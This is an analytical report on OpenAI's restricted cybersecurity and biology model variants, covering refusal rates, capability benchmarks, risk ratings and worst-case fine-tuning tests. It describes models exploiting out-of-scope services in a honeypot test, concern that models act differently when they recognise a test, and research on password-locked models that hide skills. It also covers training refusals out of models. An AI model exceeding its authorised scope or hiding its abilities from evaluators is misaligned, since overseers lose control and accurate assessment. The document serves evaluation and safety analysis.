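| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue, without system-level guardrails | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The rate rises by 93.5 percentage points from the first row to the last. Removing the guardrails accounts for 0.5 points, and switching to the retrained model accounts for the other 93.0.

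Sol itself refuses 98% of these requests, so a classifier has very little left to block. The guardrails still seem to stop about a quarter of the 2% that Sol does not refuse.

The split also depends on the order of the two changes. A request succeeds only if the guardrails let it through and the model answers it, so the change made second appears to account for most of the increase. OpenAI removed Sol's guardrails first and changed the model second, and it gives no figure for GPT-5.6-Cyber with Sol's guardrails in place. If those guardrails blocked 90% of the requests the variant would otherwise answer, retraining alone would raise the rate from 1.5% to only 9.5%, and removing the guardrails afterwards would add the remaining 85.5 points.

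The comparison does support the narrower claim that vetting and account security matter far more for Red than for Blue. For requests like these, someone who steals a Red account gets an answer nearly every time, while a stolen Blue account gives almost no advantage over an ordinary subscription.

The figure for GPT-5.5-Cyber shows how far two models in the same tier can differ. In May, OpenAI called it the most permissive option, but it complied with only 57.3% of the advanced requests, and security researchers complained of persistent refusals. OpenAI does not specify whether the May preview or the June version received that score. It also gives no rate for GPT-5.5, so the effect of the Cyber variant's training on compliance is unknown.

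Outsiders cannot check any of these rates because OpenAI has not published the requests, their number or the rules for grading the answers. The number matters for the smallest difference in the table, because half a percentage point would be a single request in a set of 200. The choice of requests matters more. OpenAI designed the set to show the reduction in refusals, so it covers the area where the two models differ most, and typical security questions would produce a much smaller gap.

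The rate also counts a request as completed whenever the model responds, so an exploit that fails to run may count as much as one that works. In the four-factor formula, 95.0% is an estimate of compliance. Multiplying it by a benchmark score to get "useful help" would be wrong, because the benchmark uses different tasks and its score already includes any refusals.

According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, security researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The 2.0% rate makes that complaint plausible for exploit work, but it is not evidence that Blue hampers code review or incident response, which the test does not cover.

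### GPT-5.6-Cyber's skill compared with Sol's

If retraining had raised skill as much as compliance, GPT-5.6-Cyber would have beaten Sol easily on every capability test. OpenAI's results were mixed.

| Test | Task | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Internal zero-day test | Find new flaws in current open-source software and judge their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
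| Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing | Find flaws, demonstrate them and write them up | Sol |
| ExploitBench, limit of 300 turns | Develop a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into a full exploit | Sol |

The Next Web concludes that the extra training helped with attacking but did not improve the surrounding work across the board. The report-writing result is consistent with this, since OpenAI believes the variant lost points there because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. That is a problem for a defender who has to persuade a maintainer to fix a flaw, but it would hardly matter to an attacker. A single score for both finding a flaw and describing it well can therefore fall even when the ability to find flaws, which is the more dangerous skill, has not declined.

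ExploitBench fits this pattern less well. It is also an offensive test, and it is harder than ExploitGym because more of V8's protections stay on and the model gets less information about the flaw. Sol did best within 300 turns (steps in which the model acts and sees the result) and used fewer tokens per solved task. Sol's lead narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns.

One explanation is that the variant works at greater length, which OpenAI says is true of its reasoning in general, so a limit on turns stops it at an earlier stage of the task. If so, a tester who stopped at 300 turns would underestimate what the variant could do for a user with the time and money for longer runs. OpenAI does not report that the variant overtook Sol with the larger limit, so the result is still evidence against a general gain in exploit skill.

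OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber on real software, where it found two previously unknown flaws in V8. Google fixed one of them, the high-severity CVE-2026-15903. OpenAI reports at least five more flaws in a mobile operating system, three critical ones in a database and over 400 privilege-escalation flaws in an operating system kernel. These findings are better evidence of practical ability than a benchmark, but OpenAI describes no matching search with Sol, so it is unclear how many of the flaws the base model would have found.

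A customer's praise has the same weakness. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. He was comparing it with earlier models, and OpenAI chose the quotation.

### GPT-6 Cyber and its base model

GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, makes it easier to separate the effect of specialised training from that of a better base model. It is based on GPT-6 Astra and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber*, was trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set.

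GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, Astra 42.4% and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. Astra, the new general model, scored 10.3 points higher than the old specialised model, and the new specialised version added another 6.1 points. OpenAI advertises a 51% relative improvement for GPT-6 Cyber over GPT-5.6-Cyber, but the relative improvement over Astra is 14%.

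ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports a recall of 40.3% for GPT-6 Cyber and 32% for Astra on a new test of web penetration testing. Recall is the share of the flaws present that a model finds. Testing the base model therefore gives a reasonable but low first estimate of its variant's capability.

The two models differed in compliance on a test called RemoteExploitBench. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra, with Daybreak Blue access, refused all of them. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, in which it could not get an exploit to work remotely. If one failure is 5% of the total, the test had about 20 tasks. With so few tasks, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 75% to almost 100%.

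This 95% is more informative than the 95.0% that GPT-5.6-Cyber scored in August, because here the model had to succeed, not just respond. Astra's zero doesn't show whether it could have done the tasks. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop. Comparing the models only on tasks that both attempt is the right way to isolate skill.

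In OpenAI's tests on the Linux kernel, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and developed working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same testing system. Sol belongs to the previous generation, lacks the specialised training, and may have refused some of the work, so the nearly sixfold increase cannot be attributed to any one of these differences. TechCrunch put the cost of the bug hunt at $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per working exploit. That price would be little obstacle to a serious attacker with access to such a model.

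Independent checking is limited. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* cites a security outlet that regards the benchmark results and bug fixes as unverified vendor claims. The Firefox findings have firmer support because Mozilla itself classified 81 of the new flaws as high severity and has released fixes for many of them. Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer, says in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) that several generations of frontier models had already helped to harden the browser. Finding more flaws after that suggests an advance over earlier models, although a longer or better-funded search could have found some of the same flaws.

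Dragos, a company that secures industrial equipment, tested Daybreak Red models in a laboratory copy of a power plant. Its chief AI officer, Rob T. Lee, reports that the model, given almost no information, distinguished the industrial equipment from ordinary computers and found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages protective relays. Dragos is OpenAI's partner in the project, but its account comes from outside OpenAI and concerns systems where a mistake could cut off electricity.

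### Staying within the authorised scope

A model that agrees to attack one system may also attack another without authorisation. OpenAI tests for this with ExploitGym Honeypot, which puts an out-of-scope service within the model's reach and records whether the model exploits it. Without the deployment's safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber exploited the out-of-scope service in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, according to International Business Times Australia. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did not exploit it in any graded run.

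When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, it warned of misalignment in general terms and advised customers to isolate the model, but did not give a rate. It published the 5.51% rate three months later, as the baseline for the new model's improvement. That was probably the most useful number OpenAI could have given in August to anyone running the older variant near live systems.

GPT-6 Cyber's improvement is large, but the test may overstate it. OpenAI modelled the honeypot on the break-in at Hugging Face, and CyberScoop reported that the model's training included a simulated evaluation that mimicked the same incident. If the honeypot and the simulation are similar, part of the score reflects practice. The Insider, citing The Verge, reports that OpenAI also worries that models may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

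GPT-6 Cyber refuses far fewer advanced requests than Astra and leaves the authorised area far less often than GPT-5.6-Cyber. A developer can evidently reduce refusals without making the model prone to acting on unauthorised targets.

### Why very different models share a rating

OpenAI rated both Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High, but not Critical, for cyber capability. The shared rating is consistent with the gap in their completion rates because it is based on what a model can do, and the two models differ mainly in which requests they refuse. High is also a broad category, which in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes Sol and the two cheaper models in the same family, Terra and Luna.

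Given suitable tools and access, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in multiple well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a human directing each step, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber seems close to that description, given what it found in V8, a mobile operating system and a kernel. It may fall short on autonomy, since OpenAI's researchers took part in the V8 work and the company does not specify how much they steered it. OpenAI says only that the gains on specialised tasks were not sufficient for Critical, and it postponed the system card.

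There is good reason to exclude compliance from such a rating. If refusals counted, a developer could lower a model's rating by training it to refuse, but anyone who stole the weights could remove those refusals with a little fine-tuning. The rating would then understate the danger of a stolen model.

But OpenAI uses the rating to decide what safeguards a model needs, and refusals are among Sol's safeguards. OpenAI trained most of these refusals out of GPT-5.6-Cyber for advanced work and relied on controls outside the model instead. A reader who knows only that both models are rated High would not guess that GPT-5.6-Cyber answers nearly every request for an exploit and Sol almost none. It would be better to keep the threshold unchanged and publish a completion rate for each level of access beside the rating, as OpenAI did in August for one set of requests.

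The same pattern recurred in November, one rating level higher. Astra had reached Critical by September, before GPT-6 Cyber came out with that rating, so the specialised training did not cause the change. News reports nevertheless presented the rating as a step up from GPT-5.6-Cyber's High. OpenAI trained refusals out of GPT-6 Cyber but added or strengthened a narrower set of safeguards outside the weights, including checks that block some high-risk assistance and a default rule that API requests must come from approved networks.

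## What do the restricted biology variants show?

For cybersecurity, OpenAI has published both capability scores and a measure of compliance. Its June 2026 card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology variant trained to refuse less, gives capability scores but no refusal rates. The variant scored close to its base model, GPT-5.5, on most tests of dangerous skills. OpenAI published a refusal rate for one test in October, with the next model.

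### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer sophisticated biology questions but not to help with weapons. The two are hard to separate, because a question about a failed virus culture could come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone trying to make a weapon. OpenAI does not specify how the model should treat a request that would help a weapon-maker but shows no sign of malice.

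No monitor blocks unsafe answers as they appear, so OpenAI looks for misuse afterwards, using classifiers, account records, information from customers and, in some cases, specialist review. It can then revoke access, but the user keeps any answers already received.

The main safeguard is vetting. OpenAI reviews an applicant's mission, intended use and governance, and runs business verification and compliance checks on non-government applicants. Customers must also have controls to prevent insiders from misusing the model.

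In return, customers get a somewhat better research assistant. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 beat GPT-5.5 on all four of OpenAI's tests of useful work, by 1.2 percentage points in genomics, 2.4 in medicinal chemistry, 4.6 on tasks from practising researchers and 7.4 on laboratory protocols. In genomics it also used 31% fewer tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026), and that saving in computation may matter more than the gain in accuracy. The first GPT-Rosalind had a similarly modest lead, scoring 0.751 on BixBench, a public bioinformatics test, against 0.732 for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*.

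### Six tests of dangerous capability

OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 High but not Critical for biological and chemical risk, the same rating as GPT-5.5. The rating draws on six tests.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Fix errors in published lab protocols | 37.3% | 36.4% | −0.9 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fix errors in unpublished lab protocols | 44.1% | 53.31% | +9.2 |
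| Biorisk knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on the stages of making a biological threat | 78.3% | 81.1% | +2.8 |
| Virology troubleshooting | Pick all the correct causes and fixes for a failed experiment | 53.7% | 51.2% | −2.5 |
| Protein binding | Tell a working protein from similar ones that do not work | 0.4% | 3.13% | +2.7 |
| DNA design | Design DNA that binds to given proteins | 13.82% | 13.64% | −0.2 |

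OpenAI writes that the variant meets or exceeds GPT-5.5 on every test except virology, but by its own figures the variant also scored slightly lower on ProtocolQA and DNA design. The 0.9-point gap on ProtocolQA is about one of its 108 questions, and the two DNA design scores correspond to 75 and 76 successes on 550 prompts. OpenAI could fairly have called these results ties, but "meet or exceed" is inaccurate.

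The lack of specific virology training may explain why that score did not improve. OpenAI does not say how many virology questions it used from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. SecureBio's own evaluations include a virology test with 322 questions. If OpenAI's set was about that size, a gap of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance.

Two of the tests have a stated threshold for concern, and the models scored far below both. For DNA design, the threshold is an 80% win rate against a simple, freely available design program. Even GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses extra computing power, reached 16.5%.

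For protein binding, OpenAI set the level at 50%, but the scores are harder to interpret. The model is given five similar candidates and isn't told that exactly one binds to the target. A score labelled "pass@4" usually means at least one correct answer in four attempts. With four attempts, someone who knew that only one protein worked and guessed at random would succeed 59% of the time. Tossing a coin for each candidate, with all five needing to be right, would succeed about 12% of the time over four attempts, and both models scored lower than that.

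One possible reason is that OpenAI chose candidates that a structure-prediction program had rated as likely binders. A model that relies on those ratings would label several of them as working and be marked wrong, even if it could rank the five quite well. Not telling the model how many candidates work is realistic, since a scientist would not know either. But the 3.13% result may reflect how the models answer as much as what they have learned about proteins.

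### Is the largest gain real?

The 9.2-point gain on TroubleshootingBench is the largest in the table and matters most for risk, because the test covers hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print. Without that knowledge, someone who intends harm could struggle even with a textbook. Scientists with PhDs wrote the 156 questions, three for each of 52 protocols they had used themselves.

A different set of 156 questions would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary from one such set to another. If each model answers each question once, and the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

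√[(0.533 × 0.467 + 0.441 × 0.559) / 156] ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points

The gain is about 1.6 times its standard error. A 95% confidence interval runs from −1.8 to 20.3 points, so on this calculation the true difference could be zero, or it could be more than twice the reported gain. Picking out the largest of six differences also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the two models were equally good on all six tests and the tests were independent, at least one gap this large relative to its standard error would turn up almost half the time.

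However, the calculation treats the models as if they answered different questions. They presumably answered the same questions, and both are likely to miss the hard ones. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by counting only the questions on which the models disagree. If they disagreed on 40 questions, with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 right on 27 and GPT-5.5 right on 13, the gain would be 14 questions, or 9.0 points, and its standard error would fall to about 4.0 points. If success by one model were unrelated to success by the other, they would disagree on about 79 questions, and pairing would not help.

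Averaging several attempts at each question also reduces the error, because a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. OpenAI probably did this, because 53.31% of 156 is not a whole number of questions. If half of the variance came from differences between attempts, averaging more of them would cut the unpaired error from 5.6 to 4.0 points at best, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

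Grouping the questions has the opposite effect. The three questions on a protocol share an author, a technique and often background knowledge, so they carry less information than three unrelated questions. With three questions per protocol, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 2r, where r is the correlation between results within a protocol. If r is 1, the test in effect has only 52 questions.

The table applies pairing and grouping to the reported gain. The correlations are invented, because OpenAI has not published results for individual questions.

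| Assumption | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, all questions independent | 5.6 | −1.8 to 20.3 |
| Paired, correlation of 0.5 between the models | 4.0 | 1.4 to 17.0 |
| Paired as above, with r = 0.3 within each protocol | 5.0 | −0.7 to 19.1 |

Only OpenAI can calculate the two numbers that determine whether the gain is statistically significant by the usual test. It could resolve the question by publishing a paired standard error, grouped by protocol.

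The variant also gained 7.4 points on OpenAI's separate test of real laboratory protocols, which likewise used unpublished data, but gained nothing on ProtocolQA, which uses well-known published protocols. A real improvement in practical troubleshooting seems more likely than not, but its size is very uncertain.

The protein result is statistically stronger, despite the smaller gap. If each of the 492 binding sites supplied one task, the variant solved about 15 tasks and GPT-5.5 about two. The gain would be 2.7 percentage points, with an unpaired standard error of 0.8. Grouping matters here too, because the sites belong to only 43 target proteins, and a few easy targets could account for most of the successes.

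### What the card leaves out

OpenAI's rating covers both chemical and biological risk, but all six risk tests are about biology. The only chemistry result in the card comes from a drug design test, which measures useful work rather than risk. This gap is notable because OpenAI promotes the variant for medicinal chemistry.

OpenAI gives no scores to support its cyber finding. For AI self-improvement and general behaviour, it relies on results from GPT-5.5, although Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. The card has no results on jailbreaks or on how the variant behaves as an agent with access to a customer's files and tools.

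The lack of compliance figures is more serious. At least three would have been useful: how often GPT-5.5 refuses legitimate but sensitive biology questions, how often the variant refuses them, and how often the variant refuses weapons-related requests. The third matters most because no classifier blocks the variant's harmful answers before they reach the user.

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a suitable kind of test, with 542 biology prompts in three tiers. The top tier covers topics that SecureBio thinks should be restricted, the middle tier covers risky topics that verified researchers should be able to ask about, and the lowest covers biology that should be open to everyone. A good variant for vetted scientists would refuse the top tier and answer the other two. Checking this requires a refusal rate for each tier, because a single overall rate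 doesn't show which prompts the variant refused.

One measurement at launch would not be enough, because SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Between early October and early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%.

Refusals can also change between versions of a model before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers a general OpenAI model tested with several sets of safeguards. With the system-level classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. With the full production safeguards on, it always refused, so the classifiers had hidden the weakness. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request with the classifiers off. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 does not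 have real-time blocking, so its customers would be directly exposed to a similar weakness.

### GPT-Rosalind-6

OpenAI published a refusal rate for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in October, when it released the model's successor, GPT-Rosalind-6. On the biorisk knowledge test, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused 1.8% of the questions, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%, according to Infobae. GPT-Rosalind-6, the newest restricted model, refused about five times as often as its predecessor.

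GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra have the same weights, so comparing their scores helps show how refusals affect a capability test. With refusals not counted as correct, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and Astra 63.3%, a 15-point gap that the weights cannot explain. On the questions they answered, the two were about equally accurate, at roughly 86% for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 89% for Astra.

Those last two percentages are approximate. The score is based on the most common of 32 answers to each question, while the refusal rate probably counts individual attempts. This would explain why GPT-Rosalind-6's adjusted score, which treats every refusal as correct, is 85.0% rather than the 87.7% you would get by adding the refusal rate to the score.

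The comparison casts doubt on the June result for the same test. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 2.8 points higher than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI did not say how often GPT-5.5 had refused. If GPT-5.5 refused even a few per cent more of the questions than the variant did, the lead might not reflect any added knowledge. Unadjusted scores would also rank GPT-Rosalind-6 (78.3%) below GPT-Rosalind-5.5 (81.1%).

The adjusted score, by contrast, can be too high because it assumes that the model would have answered every refused question correctly. This can make a more cautious model look more capable, so the score works best as an upper limit. GPT-Rosalind-6's adjusted score is above the 80% that OpenAI takes as a sign of High capability, while its unadjusted score is below 80%.

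GPT-Rosalind-6 also shows that specialised training may matter little compared with a better base model. OpenAI gave it no extra biology training, yet it beat GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by 20.7 points in medicinal chemistry, 21.0 in genomics and 17.3 on tasks from practising scientists. In June, specialised training had added 1.2 to 4.6 points on the same three kinds of work. Similarly, among the cyber models, Astra outscored the older GPT-5.6-Cyber on exploits.

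These gains come from OpenAI's October comparison, whose figures can't safely be compared with June's. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.4% on the practising scientists' tasks in June but 44.0% in October, on what appears to be the same benchmark. Comparing June's 63.4% with GPT-Rosalind-6's 61.3% would therefore wrongly suggest that the new model was slightly worse. Infobae adds that OpenAI used the largest reasoning budget it had tested, and that the genomics test ran in a different set-up from the product.

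One setting can shift a score by as much as the score gaps in the June card. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI corrected one of Astra's results on a SecureBio biology test from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had used web search and the models in the comparison had not.

OpenAI has also changed its risk tests. The addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 keeps the four tests of laboratory skill and knowledge but replaces the protein binding and DNA design tests with four new ones, including predicting how a protein functions and whether coronaviruses can enter cells. The change may make the assessment more relevant, but it means GPT-Rosalind-6 can no longer be compared with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on design skills.

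### Research and Discovery access

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes how the company now divides its biology customers into two tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for frontier biology and requires a separate review.

| Tier | Models | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Rosalind 5.5 | Its own biological safeguards, with stricter monitoring than Research |
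| Research | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Its own biological safeguards, with less strict monitoring |

The June card predates OpenAI's description of these tiers and covers a single set of safeguards. If the weights have not changed, its capability scores should still be a fair guide to Discovery, but its description of the safeguards may not be. OpenAI has not published a refusal rate for either tier's version of Rosalind 5.5, so the 1.8% rate could apply to one of them or to a test set-up that no customer uses.

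Research customers can keep using the older model for existing work. If the October rates hold in practice, a scientist can often get an answer from the older model when the new one refuses, so GPT-Rosalind-6's stricter behaviour adds little protection against a Research customer while both models are available.

OpenAI approves organisations, but each customer's administrators decide who can use the model. In company workspaces with custom roles, a user can still get a permission from one role when it is turned off in another, so a settings mistake could give the model to staff who should not have it. OpenAI tells administrators to review every role a user holds. It also bars customers from building the model into products for outsiders and requires separate approval to access it from other software through the API.

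Laboratories at US universities can apply through a separate academic plan, under which the lead scientist manages access. OpenAI says that approval of one laboratory does not extend to the rest of the university. The plan gives smaller research groups a way to apply, but it also requires OpenAI to rely on many more people to control access well.

### Models trained on biological sequences

Some biology models work with DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary language, so a developer cannot train them to refuse requests in the usual way. One alternative is to leave dangerous data out of the training. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further, so the protection has to hold even after other people specialise the model.

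In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), James Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans and measured how well it predicted viral sequences it had not seen. The fine-tuned model did better than the original. It also did better than a version trained on viruses that infect bacteria, so the improvement did not come merely from extra training on viruses.

They then tested whether the model could recognise mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape the immune system, although the fine-tuning data had not included that virus. It scored 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means that, given one escape mutation and one other mutation, it would rank them correctly about 60% of the time. Fine-tuning had restored some of the missing ability, but predictions this weak would have little practical use.

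Boyi Wei and colleagues (2025) introduced a broader test, BioRiskEval, in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. It measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence, which is how severe a disease a virus causes. In some cases, fine-tuning quickly recovered knowledge that the developers had tried to exclude. Even without fine-tuning, a simple statistical model could extract some of the relevant information from the model's internal activity.

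Leaving data out is therefore a weak safeguard on its own for a model that others can retrain, though it may still slow misuse and increase the expertise it requires. Both studies measured predictions about existing sequences and did not test whether anyone could use a model to make a dangerous virus. The results apply less directly to a restricted model, because an outsider would first need the weights or permission to fine-tune it.

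General models are beginning to do some of the same work. OpenAI reports in *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its latest models matched or beat specialised biology models on most of its computational protein tasks, though not on predicting a complete protein structure. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five targets. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the laboratory result does not show what GPT-6.2 could do alone.

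## Should developers train more dangerous versions in order to test them?

Black and colleagues had to retrain Evo 2 on the viruses its developers had left out to measure how weak its data filter was. A developer can do the same before release by training a private copy of its own model to be as dangerous as possible. Testing this worst-case variant gives the best estimate of what a thief or customer could turn the model into, but the developer has to create a dangerous model to get that estimate.

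The case for training more dangerous versions is strongest when the weights will become public or when a model scores just below a capability threshold. In most other cases, testing a version with its refusals removed gives much of the same information. Events in July 2026 showed that even this milder test needs strong isolation.

### Why test a version that nobody will use?

Refusals can hide nearly all of a model's ability from a test. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the model scored zero on a set of long written questions about creating a biological threat because it refused to answer them. A private copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do better at biology scored above the approximate expert baseline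 of 20%.

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its refusals with a little training, then train it further to make it more skilled. A customer may be able to do both without stealing the weights, because several developers let customers fine-tune their models. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs. It detected 56.2% of the malicious jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones.

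Suppose that 100 of 100,000 training jobs are malicious. The agent, which detects 56% of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, would miss 44 malicious jobs and flag 999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct. The agent also struggled with honest customers whose training slightly weakened a model's safety by accident. A developer that offers fine-tuning therefore can't assume that its customers' models behave like the one it tested.

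### How much more does fine-tuning reveal than prompting?

When a model scores low on a test, the tester usually can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the test failed to bring it out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Because they knew the skill was there, they could check which methods brought it out without the password.

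Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples often fully recovered the hidden skill. It could even unlock skills the researchers had hidden behind a different password. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score the answers, often worked too. The researchers warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when nobody can supply good examples, which could happen once a model is better at a task than the people testing it.

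Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game*, and built models whose hidden skills were harder to unlock. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task only fine-tuning recovered it from the models that were harder to unlock. Writing exploits is more like the code-writing task, which is a reason to distrust tests of it that rely only on prompting.

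In both studies the researchers hid the skills on purpose, whereas fine-tuning an ordinary model may teach it a skill it never had. The difference hardly matters for estimating what a thief could build, since the thief ends up with the skill either way. But it does matter for the public model, because a better prompt can bring out a skill only if the model already has it.

### What OpenAI has promised

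OpenAI committed early to worst-case tests. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised to test base models with well-designed prompts and also "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that no other developer had promised as much. He praised the commitment but found limited evidence in the company's public reports that OpenAI was keeping it. In his view, companies that skip these tests underestimate the risks of their models.

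A reader of the article objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, since users keep improving the tools around it. Another reader agreed but added that companies sometimes already have specialised versions for internal use and do not seem to test those either. That is harder to excuse, because the developer has already paid to train them.

Adler could review only what OpenAI had published, and a company may run tests it doesn't report. But The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had run its customised misuse tests only on older, less capable models. In its safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI said that GPT-4o could solve one biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires this kind of fine-tuning, and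 that it follows best practices and documents them openly.

The next version of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is narrower on this point. It calls for tests with the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. OpenAI would adjust the effort to the access it expects an attacker to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". The policy therefore no longer clearly requires a worst-case variant of a model whose weights stay private. This approach could easily leave out theft of the weights, since developers don't expect it.

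The framework's rules for specialised variants are also lenient. If OpenAI has found that a model does not reach High, versions fine-tuned from it ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. But a developer may not know whether there was such a gain until it tests the variant. The framework does rightly treat any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

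OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical under the framework. OpenAI's more recent reports on restricted variants do little to address Adler's request. For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI estimated hidden ability by counting refusals as correct answers, and it released GPT-5.6-Cyber without a system card. The August 2025 gpt-oss study is still the most detailed public example of OpenAI doing what Adler asked for.

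### The gpt-oss study

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or add a safeguard. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI therefore wanted to know whether an attacker could train it to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

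They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. This anti-refusal version served as a comparison for two more dangerous ones.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it data on biology and chemistry. Early tests had shown that it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained the model to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string of text. They kept a set of professional-level puzzles for the final test.

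They compared the biology version with three open-weight models from other developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

| Biology test | Tuned gpt-oss compared with the other open models | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | About level with Kimi K2 | One point higher |
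| Errors in published protocols | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
| Long questions on creating a threat | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Clearly higher, even before tuning | Lower |

On four more tests, run with SecureBio, the tuned versions scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The biology version was still worse than human experts at correcting protocols.

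The cybersecurity version improved so little on the professional puzzles that the gain could be due to chance, and it still scored below o3. Wallace and colleagues also tested the models in five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored zero, so those results cannot show which model is more dangerous.

Refusals explain much of the difference between the biology and cyber results. The biology gains came mostly from removing refusals and adding the browser. In the cyber tests, the original model never refused, so anti-refusal training could not help, and the browser helped it make progress only 4% of the time. The cyber version failed mainly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too early.

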